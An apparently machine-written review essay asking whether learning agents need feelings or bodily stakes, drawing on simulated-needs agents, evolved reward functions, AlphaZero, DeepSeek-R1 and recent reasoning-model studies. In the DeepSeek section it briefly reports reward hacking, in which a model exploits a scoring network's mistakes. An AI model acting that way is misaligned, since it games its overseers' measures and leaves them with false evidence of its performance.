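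The team's most recent experiment bears directly on the question. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), all three needs could kill the agent. Drinking relieved its thirst but put it under water, where it lost oxygen. The agent could respond to an urgent need by making its readings of that need more accurate, as before, or by increasing its preference for whatever would relieve the need. On the original eleven layouts, the agents survived for the following average share of each 120-step episode:

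| Response to an urgent need | Share of episode survived |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| More accurate readings | 83% |
| Stronger preference for relief | 67% |
| Both | 94% |

The gain from stronger preferences alone could have been due to chance. But across 72 further layouts, stronger preferences raised survival by an average of 8 percentage points, and the two responses together helped by more than the sum of their separate effects.

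Any designer could give a reinforcement learner a stronger preference for water when thirsty by making the reward for drinking grow with thirst. Grimbly and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can support survival equally well, so behaviour doesn't reveal which one an animal, or a reinforcement learner with bodily needs, is using. They recommend also measuring what happens inside the agent, such as how uncertain it is and how close its needs come to their limits.

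In a longer comparison, agents with stronger preferences encountered a narrower range of bodily states because they relieved their needs before they became extreme. They learned slightly more about the states they did encounter but less about their bodies overall. An agent that relieves its needs early may therefore be less prepared for an unusual emergency. This is some evidence against the idea that needs make learning more open-ended.

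A learner with several rewards could probably reproduce most of what the Solms team's agent does. It would need some way to value information, and a crude one can make things worse, as Hodson and colleagues' simple bonus did. But the Solms agent's method is a calculation that a designer could add to a reinforcement learner. No published comparison removes feeling from the agent and leaves the rest of the mechanism in place, so we can't tell from the survival figures whether feeling contributes anything.

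### The place preference test

At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu on non-human consciousness, the organisers asked the experts, most of whom studied animals, which single test gave the best evidence that a creature is conscious. *Hedonic place preference* won this informal poll. An animal that tends to stay in the part of its tank where it receives food may be acting on instinct. But zebrafish also return to places where experimenters have given them cocaine or morphine, which have no nutritional value. The natural explanation is that the fish like how the drugs make them feel.

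Solms and colleagues propose a test in which their agent first learns that certain signals reliably lead to relief from one of its needs, then encounters the signals without the relief. They predict that the agent would wrongly infer that it could meet the need where the signals appear, give that need priority and keep returning. Eventually the unmet need would grow large enough to override the mistake. They have not yet reported a trial.

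An ordinary value learner, which stores one number for each place and has no model of its body, should behave in much the same way. Suppose it values the place with the signals at 8 and another place at 3, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the first place now gives nothing, its value falls to 7.2 after one visit and is still 3.1 after nine, so the learner goes back a tenth time before it prefers the other place.

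The comparison with zebrafish is also loose. The fish were attracted to cocaine itself, without having learned that it predicted food. The agent would be following a signal that used to be accurate. A closer imitation would use a new substance that directly altered the agent's readings of its own body.

Solms and colleagues raise the most serious problem themselves. They imagine a "zombie", a system that behaves like a conscious one but feels nothing, whose faulty sensor registers cocaine as nutritious. It would pass the test, though it would soon run out of fuel. They therefore accept that passing would not show that their agent feels anything, and say that researchers must look at the mechanism behind the behaviour. They think even an agent gently pushed away from its preferred state could be feeling something if it had the right mechanism.

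Examining the mechanism is reasonable, since behaviour alone can't settle the matter, but it brings back the disagreement about which mechanisms are enough. The zombie's faulty sensor and the agent's misleading signals both produce a false belief about food. The agent is supposed to differ because it has "felt uncertainty", but the test was meant to find out whether its uncertainty is felt. A greenhouse controller could estimate temperature, humidity and soil moisture from noisy sensors, deal with the most urgent problem first and revise its plan if the soil stayed dry. Few people would say that it felt anxious. Solms and colleagues could reply that the plants' condition isn't the controller's own, but then the argument depends on what the agent has at stake, which so far is a set of numbers in a simulator.

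Solms said in 2025 that the team was drawing up a list of tests and wanted other researchers to agree on them in advance, so that nobody could change the criteria afterwards. He expected the agent to pass some of the central tests within three to five years. The team is also developing a virtual-reality version of the agent's world for human volunteers, who can report what they feel as they look for resources. Their reports could show whether people's feelings rise and fall with the quantities in the agent's model. A close match would support the theory as an account of human feeling and somewhat strengthen the case that the agent has feelings, but it wouldn't show whether the same quantities are enough to produce feeling without a human brain.

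### Simulated bodies and living ones

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that any such program could feel. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness, and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely if AI continues on its current path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

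Solms and colleagues answer that Seth explains affect through active inference and self-maintenance, and that engineers can build both without living cells. They add that Seth himself allows for robots with real needs for energy and structural integrity. Kleiner similarly argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, someone who follows Seth has to say what life adds beyond those properties.

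In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the biological view but thinks that Seth, who shares this ground with Solms, probably went wrong in adopting such an ambitious theory of the brain as a prediction machine. If he is right, an agent that minimises expected free energy could forage very well and still have little in common with whatever produces feeling in animals. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that both the biological and the functional camps overestimate what we can conclude from the evidence and that we should remain agnostic, which seems the safest position on this agent.

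The agent's body is simulated, which matters for whether the agent could feel anything. A familiar objection to conscious computers is that a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet. One reply, in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that a simulated calculator really does add. Both points apply to the Solms team's agent, which makes real inferences about thirst although nothing in the computer is drying out. A simulation could feel if feeling consists only in the right kind of inference, but the present agent can't if feeling also requires a body that can really fail.

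Solms said in the interview that a machine should have "actual needs", such as keeping its power supply, staying at a workable temperature and avoiding damage to its parts. He said the team intends to put the architecture into a robot once the computational details work. A robot that could run out of power would have much more at stake than a program that starts again after every death. It would still not be alive in Seth's sense, and an engineer could also put an ordinary reinforcement learner in a robot with the same battery.

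## Agents whose rewards were shaped by evolution

The Solms team chose its agent's needs and the limits at which it dies, whereas hunger, thirst and pain evolved in animals. The animals that have them learn very well, which suggests an argument for affect. If an inner sense of good and bad helped animals to improve, then agents that are meant to keep improving may need one too. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tested parts of this argument with simulated agents that inherit their ability to learn and often their rewards.

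### Why evolution favours faster signals

Natural selection tests an animal by whether it survives and reproduces. The result comes late and contains very little information. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares this to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. After making millions of decisions, the owner can't tell from a bankruptcy whether the problem was the accountant or the choice of city.

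Learners that get a result after every game have a milder form of the same problem. In an example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a program plays 100 games of Pong, making 200 decisions in each, and wins 12. A simple learning method encourages all 2,400 decisions from the wins and discourages all 17,600 from the losses, including many good ones. The mistakes average out eventually, but Karpathy's program needed about 200,000 games to become slightly better than its opponent. Evolutionary search uses even less information, because it selects programs only by how well they did. Gwern cites a comparison in which it needed three to ten times as much experience as methods like Karpathy's.

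Animals get much more information than this through their senses. *Learning and evolution* points out that what an animal senses shows only indirectly how well it is doing, but evolution may be able to turn it into a signal the animal can learn from. Sweetness, for example, is an immediate sign that food contains energy, whereas the effect of a good diet on the number of offspring takes years to appear. Donald Campbell's "vicarious selectors", which Heylighen used to explain where values come from, are stand-ins of this kind.

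Gwern describes the arrangement as a slow outer test that corrects a fast inner signal. Agents learn mostly from the inner signal, and a lineage whose signal trains the wrong behavior eventually dies out. Pain is a fast inner signal compared with natural selection, but it also acts as an outer test of an animal's plans, because the animal can't simply switch it off.

Like the argument from timing, this explains why evolved learners have early signals of good and bad, but it doesn't establish the feeling claim. Selection can act on a signal only through its effects on the animal, so a felt signal and an unfelt one that produced the same behaviour would be equally good for survival.

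Learning can also make evolution work better. Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* describes a 1987 model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in which each organism has 20 connections. Its genes fix some of them as on or off and leave the others open. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings is useful, and getting close to it brings no benefit. Each organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and those that find the answer sooner tend to have more offspring.

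Suppose an organism has ten connections fixed correctly and ten open. With 1,024 ways to set the open ones, it has about a 62% chance of finding the correct settings. An organism with 19 correct connections and one fixed wrongly has no chance. The population improved only when organisms could learn, even though offspring didn't inherit what their parents had learned. Learning allowed selection to favor organisms that started out only partly right, and over the generations more of the correct settings became inborn. Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*.

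Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had to recognise the right answer when they found it, but they had no signal of whether they were getting closer to it. The model therefore supports only the evaluation claim.

### Ackley and Littman's inherited goals

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated agents that inherited such a scale. The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees where they could hide. They died if they ran out of energy or were caught by a predator, and with enough energy they could reproduce, passing on their genes with occasional mutations. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) point out in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that an agent's success depended only on what happened to it in the simulated world, not on a score from the experimenters.

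Each agent had two small neural networks. The *evaluation network* took in what the agent could see and the state of its body, and produced a single number for how good the situation was. The agent inherited this network, which stayed the same all its life. The *action network* chose where to move. The agent inherited its starting settings but changed them by learning:

1. The agent moves, and the evaluation network rates its new situation.
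2. It subtracts the rating of its previous situation from the new one.
3. If the result is positive, it becomes more likely to make the same move in similar situations. If the result is negative, it becomes less likely to do so.

An agent whose rating rose from 0.4 to 0.6 as it approached a plant would learn to approach plants. This change in rating resembles the prediction error δ with no external reward and no discount. The ratings could be wrong because nobody checked them. An agent born with a high rating for predators would learn to approach them and would probably die before passing that preference on.

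These ratings count as affect-like feedback. The agent also has more at stake than the Solms team's agent, which kept its knowledge every time it died. But it falls short of what Man and colleagues would want, because hunger doesn't gradually damage its ability to learn.

Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population: agents that learned and evolved, only learned, only evolved, had fixed random networks, or moved at random. They ran each kind 100 times, ending a run when every agent was dead or a million steps had passed. According to Mitchell, populations that only learned lasted almost as long as those that did both. Populations that only evolved did little better than those with fixed random networks, and considerably worse than those that moved at random.

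Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment, because the original account left out many of the settings and reported no statistical tests. They ran each kind of population 4,000 times and stopped each run after 2,000 steps:

| Population | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
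| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 |
| Random movement | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

Adding learning to evolving populations extended their survival by about 239 steps, while adding evolution to learning populations extended it by only 61. This is a problem for the argument from evolution, because the agents that only learned had random evaluation networks, so evolution had not shaped what they treated as good or bad. They still survived nearly as long as the agents that both learned and evolved.

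Ackley and Littman suggested that "it is easier to generate a good evaluation function than a good action function." An agent does fairly well if it just rates being near food as good, but to act well it needs the right move for many arrangements of plants, walls and predators. In a random starting population, some agents will have sensible goals by luck and can then learn how to act on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a crude inner evaluation helps an agent survive, but weak evidence that the evaluation has to evolve.

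The rebuilt version probably understates the effect of evolution, because 2,000 steps leave little time for it and 12% of the populations that learned and evolved were still alive at the end. But the agents' design mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of weighted rules, populations that learned and evolved survived 202 steps longer. Even without evolution, agents with these rules outlived neural agents that both learned and evolved.

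Ackley and Littman also let one long-lived population continue and measured how quickly different genes changed. A gene that changes slowly is probably important, because agents with mutations in it tend to die. The genes for evaluating food changed most slowly for the first 600,000 steps, and the genes for acting on food changed most slowly after that. At first the agents had to learn to approach food, so they needed to be born evaluating it as good. Later they were born approaching it, so how they evaluated it mattered less.

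Ackley and Littman saw this as a case of the Baldwin effect. They also described *shielding*, in which good inborn behaviour keeps selection from weeding out a bad evaluation network. An agent could then eat well all its life while rating food as bad. In a stable world, an inner sense of good and bad may therefore be useful at first and later decay. That could be a problem if the world then changed, because the agents would have to learn again from unreliable evaluations.

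### Selection with no reward inside the agent

Evolution can make progress even when agents have no inner signal, despite the poor survival of populations that only evolved. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) provides an example, using a simulated body, loosely modelled on a bacterium, that moves around a dish with a food source. A controller with only 20 adjustable numbers steers the body, helped by a weak built-in push towards a rough estimate of where the food is.

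The controller never receives a reward. It has a limited lifetime, which runs out twenty times more slowly when the body is near food. When that lifetime ends, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. Controllers that stay near food last longer, so they have more chances to be copied.

In one version, the food moved and the rough estimate became outdated. The share of time spent near food rose from 3.4% to between 68% and 86%, in runs with 2,048 parallel lineages and 100 controller lifetimes. In another version, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors halfway through. A controller that could no longer change steered away from the food, while an evolving population found a new way to use the sensors.

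So behaviour can improve, and recover from a change, even when no agent has a sense of good or bad. The agents' lifetimes served as an external evaluation. But the method needs many copies and lifetimes, and an individual controller can't learn from its mistakes. The controllers also had a far simpler task than Ackley and Littman's agents, whose genes specified 84 connections in a world with predators. Inner signals seem to matter most when the behaviour is too complicated for selection to find directly, or when each agent has to learn within its own life.

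Selection for survival also produced behaviour that Shkolnikov had not intended. In the first version, controllers evolved a constant backward push that froze the body's heading and, together with the built-in guidance, kept it just inside the feeding area. These controllers ignored their sensors, although Shkolnikov's hand-written controller used them and did better. An outer test of survival corrects behaviour that fails, but it doesn't favour the behaviour a designer intended if other behaviour keeps agents alive well enough.

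### The best reward may differ from the goal

Ackley and Littman had shown that agents could inherit goals, but not which goals they should inherit. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a precise problem. They separated the *fitness function*, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward function, which teaches the agent as it goes along. The optimal reward function is

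r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here R is the set of reward functions to consider, and h is the history of an agent that learns with reward r in some environment. F(h) is the fitness score of that history, and E[F(h)] is its average over all the environments the agent might face. In the experiments, rewarding the agent for fitness itself was not the best choice, although it would be the obvious one.

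In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid divided by barriers, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from one life to the next. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and its fitness rose by 1 for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

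Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty is 0.04 per step larger than the penalty for being hungry alone, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. A drink relieves thirst for about ten steps on average, so it reduces the agent's total penalty by about 0.4, starting immediately.

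An agent rewarded only for fitness gets no reward from a drink unless it then reaches the food and eats before its thirst returns. The food is at least five moves from the water, so the chance of arriving in time is at most 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance is much lower for an agent that is still wandering around the grid. With a thirst penalty, the agent doesn't have to discover the connection between drinking and later reward by luck.

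Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent drank too much and didn't eat enough.

The simplest fitness-based reward, which was positive when the agent wasn't hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest this was because it contained no negative rewards, which encourage an agent to explore. Constant "pain" also encouraged Petrowski and Gašić's agents to explore.

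In a second experiment, the food was in boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life, so nothing it did could raise its fitness during that time. The best reward function still made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, which an observer might call play or curiosity, and they were ready to eat the food when it appeared.

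An agent with unlimited time wouldn't need special rewards, because the learning method that Singh and colleagues used can in principle find the best behaviour from a fitness-based reward too. Special rewards are useful because real learners are limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, treat the choice of rewards as part of an engineer's job, and argue that an agent may serve its designer's goals better if its own goals are different. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* evolved reward functions for a similar world of food and water. It lists three situations where searching for reward functions is especially useful, all of which animals often face: environments that vary, environments that change over time, and short lives.

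These experiments are probably the best support for the argument from evolution, because they show that an agent can learn more effectively from an inner signal than from its actual goal. They also show that such a signal doesn't have to come from evolution, since Singh and colleagues found theirs by trying every reward function on a list. Their agents couldn't die, and thirst harmed them only by stopping them from eating, so a thirst penalty can help a learner whose survival is not at stake. An engineer who understood the grid could have written the penalty by hand, although it might have taken several attempts to get the size right.

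### Capture the flag

In 2018 DeepMind used outer and inner selection on a much larger scale, training a population of 30 agents to play the team game capture the flag in a version of the first-person shooter Quake. The aim was to win, but it is hard to tell from the result of a match which of the players' thousands of actions were good. Points for events within the game, such as capturing a flag, are more frequent, but an agent could collect many on its own while its team lost.

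*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains how DeepMind combined the two:

1. Each agent had its own internal rewards for events in the game, and learned to collect as much of them as possible.
2. The agents played matches against one another.
3. Agents that won too rarely were replaced by mutated copies of better ones.
4. The mutations changed the internal rewards and settings such as the learning rate, and the process continued.

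An agent whose reward encouraged it to chase points at its team's expense would lose matches, and its reward would disappear from the population. DeepMind used a similar approach for AlphaStar, the StarCraft II player it made public in January 2019.

The agents' success shows that the method can work for neural networks in a complicated game, but not how much the evolved rewards contributed, since selection was also adjusting other settings. The rewards also resembled pain and pleasure less than Ackley and Littman's did, because they were for events in the game rather than the condition of the agent's body. Agents lost their places because DeepMind's program replaced them, and in Man and colleagues' view, a population culled from outside has no real stake.

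### Rewards and learning rules that keep changing

A reward that was once useful may become harmful if the world keeps changing. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) studied how rewards for eating and moving evolve in a simulation with births and deaths. When there was too much food, evolution stopped, presumably because agents with poor rewards survived as well as the others. When food was scarcer or moved from time to time, the agents evolved smaller rewards for movement. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food.

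Agents in most such simulations can't change their rewards while they are alive. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let rewards change from parent to child. The agents lived in a simulated ecosystem, where they ate plants, exchanged goods and had offspring. Each agent inherited a set of weights from its mother, which determined how rewarding various things were, along with expectations of how much reward each thing would bring. When it had offspring, it passed on weights and expectations that it had revised based on its own experience. Human customs are passed on in this way to some extent, but genes are not.

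The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its initial rewards encouraged, did more of a beneficial one, and responded sensibly to new objects. Nobody corrected the rewards, and the agents received no explicit reward for surviving. Bailey's agents could change their goal, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner can find new ways to pursue a fixed one. Being able to change goals seems useful for open-ended learning. No person set the weights of the reward's components, but Bailey chose the components and the rule for revising them.

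Evolution shaped how animals learn as well as what they find rewarding, and engineers can automate this too. Gwern gives the example of a network trained on a maze with two arms, where the reward switches sides every so often. A network that treats each trial separately can do no better than guess. Through slow training, a network with a memory can learn a rule such as "after a few failures, try the other side", which then lets it adapt to each switch within a few trials.

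DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in 2025, applied this idea to the rules of reinforcement learning. Researchers normally write the formulas an agent uses to correct its predictions and behaviour. DiscoRL instead discovered a rule from the experience of many agents in many environments, repeatedly adjusting it so that agents using it collected more reward. The resulting rule outperformed every existing rule on a standard set of Atari games, and it also worked well in environments that were not used to discover it.

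Success in DiscoRL still meant a high score in games that people had chosen. The outer process wasn't biological evolution, and nothing was at stake for the agents. But DiscoRL is good evidence that a machine can discover how to learn from good and bad outcomes, and that the rule it discovers can work better than one written by hand. It also weakens the link between learning and the history that produced it, because anyone can copy the finished rule into a new agent. Generations of death may explain how an evolved reward function arose, but if a programmer copied one of Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks into an agent that could never die, the agent would learn from it in the same way.

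## Game players and language models trained on a bare score

Companies have already built very capable systems that learn without anything like a life to lose. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, with a separate network for each game. It played against itself, and its only outside feedback was the result of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The network learned from these results to estimate who would win from any position. AlphaZero used the estimates to search possible continuations for better moves, and the network then learned to suggest those moves sooner.

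AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours of training. In a later 1,000-game match between them, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It had no human games to copy, so its training did not include people's judgments about which moves were good.

AlphaZero is a partial counterexample to the argument from timing. The result of a game arrives only at the end, but from those results the network learned, without any risk to itself, a value function that estimates the likely outcome during play and so gives early warning of a loss. It also had two advantages over animals. It knew the exact rules of its world, and it could play 44 million practice games of chess, whereas an animal that had to fail so often before it learned would die first.

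### Training on answers that a program can check

Most questions people ask a language model don't end in a win or a loss. But a computer can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems, and developers can use the result as a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way.

The purest version is a model called R1-Zero. It started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text. Developers usually show such a model many examples of good reasoning before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The training repeats four steps:

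1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer by fixed rules, mainly according to whether it is correct.
3. The program compares each score with the average of the group.
4. It adjusts the network so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it become less likely. Limits on each adjustment keep the model from changing too much at once.

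The comparison in the third step produces a number called the *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. If only one of the four answers is correct, the average falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all four answers get the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

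Suppose DeepSeek had instead scored a correct answer as −99 and a wrong one as −100. The group's average would be −99.5, and the advantages would still be 1, −1, −1 and 1. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change them either. Tomasik showed that adding a constant to every reward often leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In this method, it also leaves every training step unchanged. Nothing here clearly corresponds to being well or badly off.

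The model also doesn't receive the score while it works. A separate program calculates the score after the answer is finished and then adjusts the network's connections. The score records whether the answer was right and doesn't reflect the model's condition, so it isn't affect-like feedback.

A bad score changes the model's weights, so the model has a stake in the loose sense that every learner does. But Man and colleagues had in mind a stake where a bad outcome can impair the learner, whereas a wrong answer in R1-Zero's training normally leads to a correction that should make the model better at the task.

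The training lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step, and the model wrote about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek tested it on the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it wrote several answers to each problem and submitted the most common one, it reached 86.7%, well above the average human contestant.

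Its answers also grew longer, from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often. In one answer, it stopped partway through an equation, wrote of an "aha moment" and went back over its steps.

Training may have made second looks more common because answers containing them were correct more often, not because the model felt that something had gone wrong. The model could have learned from human text how people sound when they catch a mistake, so the reward only had to make that kind of text more frequent.

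R1-Zero did much worse outside the subjects with checkable answers, such as on writing and general questions. Its reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added human-like examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which made the answers easier to read but slightly worse.

DeepSeek also needed to score answers that have no single correct version. It trained one neural network to predict which of two answers was more helpful, using 66,000 pairs, and another to recognise unsafe answers. It used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which R1 learns to exploit a scoring network's mistakes. It did not use neural networks to score mathematics and code.

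This may lend some support to the view that artificial agents need something like pain and pleasure. Animals have no answer key, but their feelings give them some kind of score wherever they go. A machine that has to act where nobody can check its answers might need something similar. But pain and pleasure are reliable only about a fairly small range of things, mostly to do with the body. A person can't use them to determine whether an essay is fair or a historical claim is true. In those cases people, too, depend on other people's judgement and learn to please the judge.

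### One number or several

The idea that reward might be sufficient for all of this is older than R1. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, proposed it in 2021 with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton in *Reward is Enough*. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel whose reward depends on reducing its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness also has to see, remember and plan. They argued that in a rich enough environment, a learner that gets better at collecting a simple reward will acquire these abilities along the way.

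The hypothesis applies equally to the squirrel, whose reward reflects the condition of its own body, and to the robot, whose reward doesn't, so it conflicts with the stake claim. But it concerns what a good enough learner would eventually achieve, and Silver and colleagues didn't guarantee how much experience that would take. A defender of affect could accept the hypothesis and still think that only a creature with feelings learns fast enough for it to matter.

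In the best-known reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to a different part of the hypothesis, Silver and colleagues' definition of reward as a *scalar*, or single number. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and different attitudes to risk, and they treated methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues think agents should normally keep their objectives separate, because animals seem to and because a large gain on one objective can offset a serious harm on another when both are combined into a single total.

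The simplest kind of total does have a definite blind spot. Suppose an agent has three plans, which give it these amounts of food and safety:

| Plan | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Feast in the open | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in the burrow | 0 | 10 |
| Eat near the burrow | 4 | 4 |

If the reward is a weighted sum, with weight w on food and 1 − w on safety, the three plans earn 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always earns at least 5, so the agent never eats near the burrow, even though the other plans leave it either starving or exposed.

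A different single number solves the problem, as it did for the animal in the burning building. If the reward is the smaller of the two amounts, the plans earn 0, 0 and 4, and the agent makes the sensible choice. Keeping the objectives separate has a more lasting advantage, because an agent that has learned about food and safety separately can change its priorities as soon as its situation changes, while one that has stored only the total has to relearn much about both.

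This is a good argument for using several rewards, as is the Solms team's case for keeping needs separate, but none of those rewards has to measure the program's own condition.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that models trained on human data are approaching the limit of what they can learn from it in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. They argue that to go further, agents will have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a language a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

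They also want rewards to come from results in the world rather than from a person's opinion of an untried plan. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than someone who has only read it. Their list of possible signals includes hunger, pleasure and pain, along with profit, exam results and energy use. Pain is therefore one measurement among many in their account, and an agent working on a person's fitness could use that person's heart rate instead of any condition of its own. They also suggest that people's feedback could adjust which signals the agent pursues, mainly to keep it safe.

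Silver and Sutton's proposal is a direct alternative to Man and Damasio's. Both hold that an agent needs consequences from the world and not just human text, but Silver and Sutton don't require those consequences to affect the agent itself. AlphaProof is good evidence for their view in mathematics, where each attempt takes little time and a computer can check the result. It is weaker evidence about fitness or farming, where results take months and an agent can't make 100 million attempts.

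### New abilities or more reliable ones

If training on a score only makes a model use what it already knows more reliably, then its reasoning comes mostly from the human text it learned from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with enough attempts.

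The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. Imagine a test with two problems. Before training, a model solves each of them 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt at each, training raises the average score from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the untrained model solves each problem with a probability of 99.4%, while the trained model still solves only the first. Training has made the model far more useful and also narrowed what it can do.

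Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods don't produce fundamentally new patterns of reasoning, and that trained models stay within the limits of the models they started from. They suggested two possible reasons, neither of which involves a lack of feelings or stakes. The methods may explore the enormous space of possible texts poorly, or the models may need to act in an environment over many turns to get really new experience.

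Other researchers got different results by changing the training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it was given. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen before. Reinforcement learning added real ability when the problems were difficult but not out of the model's reach, and when earlier training had left room for improvement.

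*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) answers Yue and colleagues more directly. It argues that training a model on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can take it beyond its original limits.

The choice of problems would matter under DeepSeek's method because the model learns from a group of answers only when their scores differ. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 answers then has only about a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. In nearly all groups, every answer gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. If it solves a problem once in ten attempts, the chance is about 81%. A model that practises on the easier problems may eventually improve enough to learn from the harder ones.

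The original finding therefore seems to reflect a limit of particular training runs, not of reward in general. AlphaZero also suggests this, because it started with random moves and had no human games to learn from.

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also matters less when a task is long. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99%, it will succeed in more than one attempt in three. Even if the trained model can do nothing that it couldn't do before, the difference would surely matter to a mathematician.

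### The proofs of late 2026

By autumn 2026, AI systems were producing proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that on 6 October the company published a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription.

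In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

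On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Waves can focus into an intense peak, as light does behind a lens. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that the most extreme focusing can't last, so a wave is much milder at most moments than at its most intense. Mathematicians proved this for waves in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, and a Lean version followed the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in the field. In the same announcement, OpenAI presented a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logical puzzles.

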